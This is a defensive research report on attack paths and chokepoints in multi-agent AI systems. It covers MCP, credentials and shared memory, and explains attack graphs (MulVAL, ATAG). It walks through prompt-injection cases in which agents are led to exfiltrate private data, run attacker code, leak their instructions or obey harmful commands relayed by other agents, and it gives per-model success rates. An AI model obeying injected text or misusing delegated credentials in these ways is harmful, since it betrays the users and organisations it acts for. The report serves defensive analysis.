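# Attack paths and chokepoints in AI agent systems: finding the components whose compromise enables the most harm

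## Agents, tools and credentials as one connected system

Attack path analysis examines how an intruder could move through a computer system, step by step, from a place anyone can reach to something worth protecting. An *attack path* is the sequence of steps, in which earlier steps make later ones possible. A *chokepoint* is a component, or a small set of components, whose protection or removal blocks a large share of the harmful paths. An analyst who finds the chokepoints knows where to focus limited attention and what to shut off first when something looks wrong.

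The analysis has become relevant to AI because organisations now run many AI agents that share tools, stored notes and credentials. A fault in one agent can therefore cause harm several steps away, in a part of the system the attacker never touched. An organisation's *agent estate* consists of all its agents, tools, shared stores and credentials.

### What an estate contains

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. People have also used the word more loosely. According to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, some customers meant systems that work alone for long stretches, and others meant something much closer to a script. The programmer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions before settling on his own, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

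An agent's model works in a loop. It receives a request, picks a tool, fills in the inputs, reads the result and picks again. An ordinary program's code sets the order of the steps, but an agent's model chooses the order as it runs, and two runs on nearly the same request can differ. A map of what could go wrong therefore has to show everything the agent could call.

A *tool* is a function an agent can call, such as sending mail, querying a database or running code. Each tool has a name, a list of expected inputs and a plain-language description that helps the model choose which tool to call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the tool call as its unit of analysis because that is when a plan written in text affects an outside system.

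Agents get many of their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. The protocol's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026) distinguishes the *host*, the application a person runs (such as a desktop assistant or code editor), from the *MCP server*, a program that offers tools and may run on the same machine or remotely. The host opens a separate connection to each server, collects the servers' tools into one registry and presents that registry to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. MCP is widely used. At its July 2026 release, the project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but automated builds can download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure doesn't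 measure how many agents are running.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that an MCP server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the host controls whatever passes between them. But the servers are still connected through the model, because results from all of them can end up in its *context*, the text it has in front of it when it chooses the next action. A server can also add or alter tools while it runs and notify the host, so a map of the system may soon be out of date.

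Three other things connect the parts of an estate. The least visible is *shared memory*, meaning any store that one agent writes and another agent (or the same agent, later) reads: a file, a database record, a search index, a page of notes. Two agents can influence each other through a shared store without exchanging a message. The model also receives memory as ordinary text in its context. In Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations that the security firm published in July 2025, the agent's "memory" was just a paragraph that the software toolkit added to the context, so whatever got into the store went straight to the model.

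A *delegated credential* is a key or token that lets an agent act with the authority of a person or an organisation. For example, once someone clicks "allow", the agent holds a token that opens that person's mailbox. The mail service can check that the token is valid, but it can't tell from the token why the agent is requesting the messages. Surapani and colleagues distinguish *authentication*, which establishes who sent a request, from *authorization*, which establishes whether the person actually delegated this request for this task. People often confuse the two, but an agent can pass the first check with a request that should fail the second.

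An *orchestrating agent*, or planner, splits a large task and hands the pieces to other agents, which may have their own memories and credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking these connections in two separate graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from and where it can flow. An email inbox appears in both graphs because it is an asset protected by a credential and any stranger can send content to it.

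### Text that an agent takes for an order

The inbox is a problem because of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in data and wrongly follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has given it an instruction without ever having had access to the system. Security people call this *indirect* prompt injection, and it matters most for an estate because an attacker needs only a way to get text in front of an agent.

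Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These send the command and the data separately, so the database engine cannot mistake one for the other. A language model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or filter for suspicious phrases, and these measures lower the odds of a successful injection. David C doubts that any of them will ever remove the risk completely. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is just as sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he regards as a failing grade in web security.

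Prompt injection also differs from *jailbreaking*, where a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers confuse the two and then ignore prompt injection, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model vendor's problem. With prompt injection the user is the victim, and what they can lose depends on what the agent can do.

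Computer security has long used the term *confused deputy* for a program with legitimate authority that an attacker tricks into using that authority for them. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the deputy makes the request with its own valid credentials, and the request looks normal to the receiving service. Programmers can fix a confused deputy in classical software, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

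Under a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model handling text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have almost no privileges. The rule is restrictive but simple for a single agent. It is harder to apply with several agents, because a mail agent with no dangerous tools can still pass a summary to a planner that can reach many of them. For the rule to hold, every agent that handles the text or a summary of it must be restricted in the same way.

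The Trail of Bits demonstrations exploit these connections between agents. The simplest one, which reproduces earlier work by Triedman and colleagues, has an orchestrating agent, an agent that reads web pages and an agent that runs code. A user asks for a summary of a web page. Text on the page leads the reading agent, which cannot run code itself, to hand work to the coding agent, and the coding agent runs the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues found that such attacks can succeed even when the individual agents have strong defences against injection, and even when an agent recognises the text as unsafe. These demonstrations used small systems set up for the purpose, so they show that the route exists but not how often it would work against a production system. They are still evidence that hardening the agents one at a time may not be enough.

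### Why clearing each tool separately can miss the danger

Reviewing an agent's tools one at a time can miss policy violations that arise only when the tools are combined. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one tool that reads internal files and another that sends requests to outside web addresses. A reviewer might approve the first because employees need their files, and the second because much of the company's software already makes such requests. But an agent with both tools can read an internal document and post it to a stranger's server, even though each tool obeys its own policy.

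What makes an attacker able to *trigger* the combination is a third ingredient, and the three together are what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some means of sending data out. It is instructive to take them two at a time. An agent that reads private files and strangers' mail, but cannot send anything, has no way to leak. One that reads private files and can send, but never sees outside text, gives an outsider no way to steer it. And an agent without private data has nothing to steal. So a reviewer who went beyond single tools and checked every pair could still approve all three pairs and miss the theft. (For other kinds of harm, two ingredients are enough. Untrusted text plus the power to change a live system will do, with no data leaving at all.)

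Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, carried out a theft of this kind over MCP. They connected a desktop assistant to a banking server, which could read one author's real account balance, and to a weather server that they had altered with fewer than 25 lines of code. When the user asked about the weather, the assistant fetched the balance through the banking server and sent it out through the weather server. MCP is designed to keep servers separate, and these two had no connection to each other, so the balance passed between them through the assistant.

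This case is limited evidence. The weather server was malicious, so a careful reading of its code would have exposed it, whereas neither Schneider and colleagues' file reader nor their web client is malicious. The assistant also asked for approval before every call, and one of the authors gave it, so the experiment does not show how often an unsuspecting user would approve. But the approval step is optional, since Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

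The ingredients of an attack can also be spread across several agents. In 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden text on a web page could lead Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a separate browsing sub-agent (reported in Willison, 2025). Someone who examined only the part that handled the files would not have found how the data could leave.

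*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Its method looks for chains of tools, so a search with a different aim might well find a lower proportion. Even so, reviewing these applications one tool at a time could miss many vulnerabilities.

Schneider and colleagues tested a version of a ban on dangerous combinations, using a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 security policies. Their software applies the strictest policy of any tool in a chain to the whole chain. In its default mode it blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets tools with different clearances work together so long as sensitive data stays inside the organisation, still blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These percentages depend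 on the catalogue and on how strict the policies are, and they count possible combinations, many of which nobody would want to use. But they suggest that a blanket ban would also stop a good deal of useful work, so an organisation that wants to keep its agents useful has to find out which connections lead to serious harm.

### An example estate

A small invented company serves as an example. It has two *entry points*, places where an attacker can put content or gain a first foothold, which are incoming email and web pages. It also has two *targets*, assets or actions whose misuse counts as harm. Customer records (T1) have a harm of 6, and production deployment (T2), the power to change the software that customers are using, has a harm of 10. The harm values are illustrative relative weights, based on the judgement that a bad deployment would be worse than misuse of the records. A real company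 would have to debate them.

Five agents and a shared notes store, S, lie between the entry points and the targets. Mail agent A reads incoming email and passes requests to planner O. Research agent B reads web pages, reports to O, and saves what it learns in S. The planner sends customer matters to refund agent F, which holds a credential for the customer records, and technical work to coding agent K, which holds a credential for production deployment. K reads the notes in S as it works.

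Written as arrows, the connections are email→A, web→B, A→O, B→O, O→F, O→K, B→S, S→K, F→T1 and K→T2. An arrow means that whoever controls the first item might be able to influence or use the second, though an injection that works on A may well fail on O. Each arrow exists for a good business reason, and a reviewer who considered them one at a time could approve all ten, but together they form five paths from an entry point to a target.

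| Path | Steps | Target | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email → A → O → F → T1 | Customer records | 6 |
| 2 | email → A → O → K → T2 | Production deployment | 10 |
| 3 | web → B → O → F → T1 | Customer records | 6 |
| 4 | web → B → O → K → T2 | Production deployment | 10 |
| 5 | web → B → S → K → T2 | Production deployment | 10 |

Path 4 has the same structure as the Trail of Bits demonstration, with a web reader, an orchestrator and an agent that handles code. A reviewer would most easily overlook path 5, because agent B never sends K a message and the planner plays no part. B reads a bad page and writes a note, and perhaps a week later K opens the notes while working on something unrelated. Trail of Bits built a demonstration with a similar delay, in which one web page planted a false "user preference" in an agent's memory and the harm came only when the agent visited a second page.

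## What an attack path is and how a graph represents it

An analyst can trace the ten arrows in the example estate by hand. Most actual estates have far more, so analysts search them with a program that requires exact definitions of each node and arrow.

An *attack graph* is a graph of all the attack steps that a model of the system allows. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, instead defines it as a compact representation of every path that ends with the intruder reaching the goal. Under either definition, the graph includes only attacks that the model allows. If the model omits the shared notes store S, path 5 will be missing from the graph, however thorough the search.

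The most important difference among attack graphs is whether a node represents the state of the whole system or a single fact about it.

### Nodes that describe the whole system

In a *state graph*, each node is a condition of the whole system. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed a graph whose nodes are stages of an attack. Each node records which machines the attacker has entered, with what privileges, and what they have changed. An edge is a single action by the attacker or by an unwitting helper, such as someone who runs a planted program. The design builds the graph from a description of the network, a profile of the attacker's skill and equipment, and templates that break known attacks into small steps, each with its conditions. Any path through the graph is an attack, even if nobody has ever combined those steps.

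Sheyner, Haines and colleagues made the idea precise in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They define an attack graph as (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ), where S is a set of states, τ is the set of allowed moves between states, S₀ is the set of possible starting states, and Sₛ is the set of states where the intruder has succeeded. An attack is a sequence of allowed moves from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ. They found attacks with a model checker, a program that explores the states of a formal model and checks for violations of a stated property, such as "the intruder never gets full control of the database machine". They proved that the resulting graph contains every attack in the model and only states that are part of an attack.

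The problem is that n yes-or-no questions about the system give up to 2ⁿ states, because each state is one combination of answers to all of them. If each of the eight components of the example estate other than email and the web is either under the attacker's influence or not, there are 256 combinations, of which 55 can arise by following the arrows. Adding a sixth agent that reads email and connects to nothing else doubles the 55 states to 110, even though the new agent gives the attacker nothing useful.

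Sheyner and colleagues ran into this growth when they extended their first network. That network had two target machines and four kinds of attack, and the tool finished in about 5 seconds with 101 reachable states. After they added two machines, four more kinds of attack and some further detail, the attack graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Model checking took five minutes and their own graph-building code took most of the two hours, so a better program could have saved time, but the graph would still have been too large for anyone to read.

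### Nodes that describe one fact or one step

A *logical attack graph* gives each fact and each step its own node. A fact might be "the attacker can influence K" or "K holds a valid deployment credential", and a step is an action that uses existing facts to make a new one true. In this graph, the unconnected sixth agent adds one fact and one step instead of doubling the graph's size. Ou, Boyer and McQueen introduced the name in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* and state that the graph's size is always polynomial in the size of the network, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

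A step is an AND node because it needs all of its preconditions, while a fact is an OR node because it needs only one step that produces it. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik) gives the example of an attacker who uses rcp, an old Unix command, to copy files from one machine to a victim's. The attacker needs a shell on the first machine, the rcp command, a network connection to the victim, and a victim that trusts the first machine. If any of these is missing, the step fails. The attacker may have several ways to get the shell, but needs only one.

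The arrows of the example estate leave this out. They form a plain *reachability graph*, in which the attacker can reach everything at the end of a chain of arrows. This is right for agent K, which can pick up bad text from either planner O or store S. But if the company starts requiring a release manager to sign off each deployment, production deployment (T2) needs an influenced K, a valid credential and a signature. The arrow K→T2 remains because K still deploys the software, so the reachability graph still wrongly includes paths 2, 4 and 5. In the logical graph, no step produces the signature, so the attacker cannot reach T2, the most harmful target in the estate.

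That conclusion holds only if the attacker can't obtain the signature. If the release manager signs based on a summary that K writes, the graph needs another step, from an influenced K to a signature, and T2 becomes reachable again. So the analyst has to list the preconditions of each step and work out how an attacker might satisfy them.

### The assumption that an attacker never loses ground

A logical graph doesn't need to represent whole-system states because it assumes *monotonicity*. Ammann and colleagues describe this roughly as meaning that nothing an attacker does interferes with the attacker's ability to do anything else. Once a precondition becomes true, it stays true, and no step may require a fact to be false. The order of the steps therefore doesn't affect what the attacker can eventually do, and the program doesn't need to track which combination of facts held at which moment.

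The computation becomes simple. It starts with the facts that hold at the outset, applies every step whose preconditions all hold, adds the new facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the original estate, without the signature, the first pass adds influence over A and B, the second adds O and S, the third adds F and K, and the fourth adds both targets. The fifth finds nothing new, so the search ends. Every pass but the last adds at least one fact, so the number of facts limits the number of passes. With N facts and M steps, the work grows no faster than N² × M. Ammann and colleagues calculated that their structure would need at most 229 nodes for the enlarged network, compared with 5,948 for Sheyner and colleagues.

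Some attacks break the assumption. Ammann and colleagues mention one that uses up a free port on an intermediate machine, so that the port is no longer available for another victim, and one that patches the vulnerability it exploited. They argue that neither affects the analysis much, because a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth, and patching the vulnerability shuts out only other attackers. In over a year of encoding attacks, their laboratory had found none that fitted the assumption worse than these two.

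The monotone assumption that attackers never lose a capability they have gained is less accurate for agent systems. Injected text influences an agent only while it remains in the agent's context, and a new session may start without it. Tokens expire, and a later note can overwrite a poisoned one. A monotone graph may therefore combine influence over the planner gained on Monday with a credential that expired on Sunday. This error adds attacks that would fail but doesn't hide attacks that would work, provided the rest of the model is right, so a defender with time to check the results can tolerate it.

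Ammann and colleagues also leave out what happens when someone catches the attacker. Sheyner and colleagues could include it, because their states record whether an alarm has gone off. In their example, an intruder who couldn't use one particular attack could still take over the database machine, but could no longer do so without setting off the alarm. A graph in which facts only accumulate cannot directly express "success before the alarm", because the alarm takes something away from the attacker. A state graph may be worth building for a small part of an estate where unnoticed theft is the main worry.

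### Deriving a path with MulVAL

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) turned these ideas into a working tool. It takes facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language, and works out everything that follows from them. Some of the facts come from a scanner on each machine, which reports the software, its settings and its known vulnerabilities. Others describe which machines the network allows to communicate, who has accounts where, and who may read or change which data.

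The rules are *Horn clauses*, each with one conclusion and a list of conditions. This one covers an attacker who moves from machine to machine:

```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between the conditions means "and", and the capitalised words are blanks to fill in. The rule means that a person P can contact machine H2 through some protocol and port if P can run code on machine H1, with whatever privileges, and the network lets H1 contact H2 in that way. The conditions inside a rule are joined by AND. Rules with the same conclusion are alternatives, so they form an OR, and MulVAL has several for "the attacker can run code on this machine". None of the conditions in these attack rules contains a "not", so the monotonicity assumption is built into the language they use.

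Ou and colleagues show a derivation on a network with a public web server, and with a file server and workstations behind a second firewall. They supposed that the web server and the file server each had a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit over the network. MulVAL then reasoned as follows:

1. The internet can contact the web server, so the attacker can.
2. The web server program is vulnerable, so the attacker can run code on that machine.
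3. The web server can contact the file server, so (by the rule above) the attacker can too.
4. The file server is vulnerable as well, so the attacker can take full control of it and change its files.
5. The workstations load their programs from the file server, so the attacker can plant a program there that someone will run.
6. The attacker can therefore run code on a workstation and read the confidential project plan stored there.

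The company's policy does not allow outsiders to read the plan, so MulVAL reported a violation and gave the derivation. An administrator can check each line of it and see which fact to change. Step 5 goes through a shared store, as path 5 does in the example estate.

Ou and colleagues also ran the tool on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations. Only one, in an image library, gave an outsider a way in. The other three were in the operating system's kernel, and an attacker could exploit them only with existing access to the machine. The AND conditions represented this requirement, whereas a graph with an arrow from each vulnerability straight to "full control" would have shown four ways in. Since the administrators trusted everyone with an account, patching the library was enough to satisfy the policy, and they did not have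 to reboot machines that had been running for months.

MulVAL analysed a synthetic network of 1,000 machines in under 4 seconds, which made it practical to analyse large networks. This time isn't directly comparable with the two hours taken by Sheyner and colleagues' model checker, which supports analyses that MulVAL doesn't. MulVAL can also do "what if" analysis, in which the administrator adds a hypothetical vulnerability and sees what follows. That suits agents well, since no scanner can certify that an agent will resist the next injection.

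MulVAL's output is only as good as the facts and rules that people give it. If a rule is wrong, MulVAL can apply it correctly and still derive a path that no attacker could use. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, tested it on 54 web-security exercises with known answers, using the output of current scanners and rules that a language model had helped write. Every exercise produced a graph in which the attacker reached the goal. But on average, those graphs contained only 53.7% of the vulnerability types that the exercise required, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those types.

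### Graphs of who can take control of what

An *identity graph* is simpler. Its nodes are machines, accounts and groups, and an arrow means "can take control of". Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) used one in *Heat-ray* to study what they called an *identity snowball attack*. An attacker who controls one machine uses the identity of whoever is logged in there to take over the other machines that person administers, then waits for more people to log in and repeats the process.

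The graph has four kinds of arrow. A machine points to every account that has logged in to it, an account points to the groups it belongs to, and both accounts and groups point to the machines they administer. The first kind runs from machine to account because whoever controls a machine also controls the accounts logged in to it. While Alice is logged in, for example, her machine keeps a digital ticket that lets it act in her name.

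Each arrow is supposed to be enough by itself, so there are no AND conditions to miss. A path from one node to another then means that an attacker who holds the first can get the second, and plain reachability gives the right answer if the arrows are right. Dunagan and colleagues collected logins for about a week, then discarded the times and made the cautious assumption that everyone would keep logging in to the same machines. Like monotonicity, this assumption may overstate what an attacker can do. They also checked the opposite extreme, in which no login recurs outside the observed period, and still found a serious threat.

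The study covered one organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. An attacker who compromised almost any machine there could go on to compromise many others. Removing an arrow from the graph corresponds to changing a setting, such as taking an account out of a group. The changes proposed by the researchers' tool cut the number of machines from which someone could launch a large-scale attack by 96%. The researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company at the time, so the figures describe what the organisation's settings allowed, not what intruders had done. The organisation became this fragile without anyone deciding it should, because many people had granted privileges that seemed reasonable locally.

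BloodHound, a widely used tool from the security firm SpecterOps, draws graphs of this kind, and these graphs now link different technologies. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes a test in which Crandell's team obtained an administrator's token for a company's GitHub account. GitHub, which stores source code, has a service that warns when someone has left a password or key in the code. The warnings included these secrets in plain text, and one secret gave access to the part of the company's Google cloud that the team was targeting. Crandell draws this as an arrow labelled "contains credentials for". A single store of secrets can have hundreds of such arrows, leading to many different systems.

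His case also shows that an identity arrow can hide a second condition. The company had already dealt with many of the warnings, and the team had to try the remaining credentials until they found one with the right access. "Contains credentials for" means "can take control of" only if the credential still works and carries enough authority. In the example estate, F→T1 and K→T2 are arrows of this kind. A→O is weaker because a bad summary from the mail agent may influence the planner without giving anyone control of it.

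### Diagrams that look like attack graphs

People often draw similar pictures for other purposes, and reading one as another leads to mistakes.

An *attack tree* starts from one goal and branches into the ways of achieving it, and then into the ways of achieving those. It can have AND and OR branches, but it repeats whatever its branches share. A tree for T2 would include B twice, once below O and once below S, so someone counting boxes could miss that both branches depend on the same agent. Trees also handle loops badly. Phillips and Swiler give the example of an attacker who leaves a machine, breaks into two others, and comes back to the first with higher privileges. (Usage varies: Ammann and colleagues call a structure an attack tree if it spells out every chain of steps separately, and an attack graph if it merges the states that the chains have in common.)

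A *data-flow diagram* shows where information moves when the system works as intended. Its arrows may point the opposite way from those in an attack graph. For example, customer records flow from T1 to refund agent F, but the attack step goes from F to T1 because the attacker uses F to get at the records. A data-flow diagram is a good starting point for an attack graph. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) use one this way in *ATAG*, where they enter the connections between agents as facts and MulVAL derives the attacks from them.

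A *provenance graph* records which outputs each agent has read and used, whereas an attack graph shows what could happen. Path 5 belongs in the attack graph as soon as K has permission to read the notes, but the provenance graph links a particular note to K only after K has read and used it. An investigator who finds that link has evidence that bad text could have travelled that way. If the link is missing and the records are complete, K hasn't used the note yet but still could.

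## Which connections let a compromise spread between agents and tools

The ten arrows in the example estate represent different kinds of connection. An email reaches mail agent A as text, and A may or may not act on it. Refund agent F holds a credential that the customer database accepts every time. An analyst has to label each arrow by kind to work out how far a compromise can spread, because the kinds fail for different reasons and need different repairs.

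### Four kinds of connection

An *influence edge* runs from X to Y when X can write text that agent Y reads. Six of the ten arrows are influence edges by themselves: email→A, web→B, A→O, B→O, O→F and O→K. The arrows B→S and S→K together make one more, because the notes B writes can affect K only if K reads them.

An *authority edge* runs from X to Y when X can act as Y or can use Y with a credential or delegated permission. F→T1 and K→T2 are authority edges.

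A *data-access edge* records what a component can read or change. It often comes with a credential, but it needs its own entry because the harm depends on the details of the access. F's credential might open one customer's record at a time or the whole table. Read permission creates risk in both directions, because an attacker who controls F can read the records, and F can read instructions that a stranger typed into the "delivery notes" box of an order form. The example has the arrow F→T1 but no arrow T1→F, so it omits the second risk.

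A *supply edge* runs from whoever can change a tool's code or description to the agents that use the tool. The example has no supply edges because it doesn't list individual tools. If K installed a code-testing tool from an outside MCP server, the server's maintainer would be one step from K and two from production deployment, closer than anyone who can only send email or publish a web page. Changing the tool's description could be enough, since K's model reads it when choosing what to call. The altered weather server in Croce and South's experiment worked through a supply edge.

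An attacker who can't change a tool may still exploit a flaw already in it. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, used automated scanners to check 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python for known types of weakness, and found at least one in 191 of them (86.0%). Their attacker plants text that leads an agent to call the flawed tool in a harmful way. The attack therefore needs both an influence edge and the flaw, which makes it an AND step in a logical attack graph. The study left out the injection, so the 86.0% covers only the flaw. That figure is provisional, because a suspicious pattern in code is not a demonstrated attack.

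### From a tool's description to a working connection

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted the tools that could serve as a step in stealing private data. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers and built software, MCP-SEC, to sort them. *External ingestion tools* bring in text that a stranger could have written, *privacy access tools* read private files or messages, and *network access tools* send text out. Each type of tool supplies one of the three ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta.

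A language model first read the descriptions of all the tools on each server together, and three reviewers checked its answers. This flagged 5,666 tools, nearly half the total. MCP-SEC then tested the flagged tools by having an agent in the code editor Cursor call them, with planted text and fake secrets where the tool allowed it. The team checked the logs to see whether each tool had fetched, read or sent what its description suggested. They confirmed this for 1,062 tools, which is 8.7% of the total and fewer than one in five of those flagged. These tools came from 370 servers, or 27.2% of the servers studied.

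A graph drawn from descriptions alone would therefore have contained more than five times as many risky tools as the tests confirmed. But some of the unconfirmed tools would probably work in a company that had set them up properly. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that the team couldn't easily get, others needed databases or desktop programs, and several didn't run reliably even with the right settings. So the confirmed figure is probably too low, at least for this sample, which included only servers that a user can start with a single command.

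The 27.2% counts every server with at least one risky tool, but only two servers offered all three capabilities needed to leak data by themselves. Two individual tools also had all three. The more common danger is that someone installs several servers that provide the three capabilities between them. Ingestion most often came from information-retrieval servers, access to private data from development and testing servers, and a way to send data out from email and messaging servers. A company that installed one of each would have all three.

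### How often an influence edge works

To test whether such sets could be exploited, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, each with one popular tool of each kind. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers. In each trial, a user asked Cursor to fetch content that contained the attacker's instructions, and the team checked whether private data arrived at an address they controlled. They ran each chain ten times with human approval of tool calls switched off.

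Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once. Each chain succeeded in between zero and eight of its ten trials, for a total of 36 successes in 100. The attacker's text reached the model every time, so the attacks failed because the model ignored the instructions or didn't complete them. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders for a record collection. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model is harder to lead through tools that have little to do with each other.

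They then tried one chain (fetch a page, read a file, send an email) with several models in up to five client programs and with three wordings of the attack. Adding up their results for the six models they named gives these totals:

| Model | Successful thefts | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
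| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |

The client program also affected whether data leaked, at least for one model. When sent the same text, GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 trials in the coding program Codex and in none of 30 trials across two other clients, Cline and Cherry Studio.

The zeros are encouraging, but they don't justify removing the edge from the graph. Even if the trials were independent, zero successes in 75 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The trials also used three fixed wordings, and a determined attacker would write new ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so a defender has to measure the rate again whenever the model changes.

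If F's credential allows it to read a record, the request succeeds every time, whereas an influence edge works only some of the time. The success rates of influence edges combine along a path. Path 1 in the example (email→A→O→F→T1) has three influence edges before it reaches F's credential. If each worked half the time, independently of the others, a single email would succeed about one time in eight, and an attacker who sent twenty emails would have about a 93% chance that at least one worked. These figures are only illustrative, and treating the emails as independent favors the attacker, since an injection that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. Still, a low success rate per attempt can offer little protection at an entry point that anyone can use as often as they like.

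The trials without human approval may also be closer to normal use than they look. According to Anthropic figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let an agent approve all its own actions.

### When the message comes from another agent

Planner O receives email content only through mail agent A, and it might check a message from A less carefully than it would check the original email.

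In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models available in July 2025 a harmful command in three ways: directly from a user, hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, and passed on by another agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models carried out the command when it came from the user and 15 when it came from the document. All 18 carried it out when it came from another agent, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which each refused it in at least one of the other two cases.

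These percentages are the share of models counted as vulnerable, meaning they complied at least once in up to 18 runs (six wordings, with at most three runs each). Results for single wordings better indicate how often the edge works. The most effective wording for the document attack worked on 77.8% of the models, and the best one for the agent-to-agent attack worked on all of them.

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that the difference comes from trust, with models applying weaker safety rules to requests from other agents. That may be right, but the receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent sent, and the command reached it without the pushy language that surrounded it in the document. The result could therefore partly reflect the loss of that language as a warning sign. Either explanation makes a planner like O a concern, because it turns whatever it has read into clean,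 businesslike instructions for other agents.

The receiving agent's tools made a large difference. In a follow-up with three of the models, the receiving agent had only a narrow tool for checking a network connection. It took the address it needed from the message and dropped the rest, so the agent-to-agent attack failed with all three. The direct and document attacks still worked with the same tool, so the extra agent helped protect the system here. With a more capable tool, still limited to a single program, the agent-to-agent attack worked with all three models again. In the example, O→F and O→K are both influence edges, but if F can only issue refunds through a fixed form and K can run code, an attacker would probably get much further through O→K.

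### ATAG: writing known attacks as rules

ATAG, Gandhi and colleagues' extension of MulVAL, treats the route a text can take and the weakness of the model that reads it as separate inputs. An analyst first records, as facts, which agents receive the user's request and produce the final output, which tools each agent has, and which agents deal with the internet or another outside service. A link between two agents has a data type and a channel, which can be short-term memory, long-term memory or a direct hand-over of one agent's output to the next. Another kind of fact covers agents that exchange data through a shared resource, as B and K do through S.

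The remaining facts concern weaknesses: which language model each agent runs on, which attacks have been shown to work on that model, and which agents lack a safeguard such as input screening. The known attacks come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues started for this purpose. It has 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves. Each record links an attack to an exact model version and includes its success rate if the source reported one. For example, the recorded success rate of a poisoned-document attack on a small Llama 3 model is 64%.

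When a company moves an agent to a new model, the database has no records for that model, so ATAG finds no attack on the agent until someone adds a record. Its results therefore don't distinguish an untested model from a safe one.

In the first of their two case studies, an application plans trips with three agents. One picks out the city and dates from the user's request, one researches the city on the web, and one writes the itinerary. ATAG derives an attack as follows:

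1. The city agent receives the request, its model has a recorded weakness to planted links, and nothing screens its input. An attacker can therefore inject instructions into it.
2. The city agent passes its output to the research agent, whose model has a recorded weakness of its own and which can reach the internet. The attacker can therefore lead it to do more than its job requires, which security people call *excessive agency*. Here it reads a page that the attacker controls.
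3. The research agent passes its findings to the itinerary agent, which produces the final output and whose model can be misled by crafted content. The user therefore receives false information.

In the attack that this derivation represents, the finished itinerary sends the traveller to a place of the attacker's choosing.

The second application answers email. An orchestrating agent directs four others that fetch messages, sort them, rank them by urgency, and draft and send replies. In the attack, one email gets the sorting agent to reveal its instructions, which the drafting agent then sends back in a reply. A second email uses what the attacker learned to get the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back their senders, subjects and opening lines. ATAG reproduced this attack too. All the agents in both applications ran on GPT-4o-mini.

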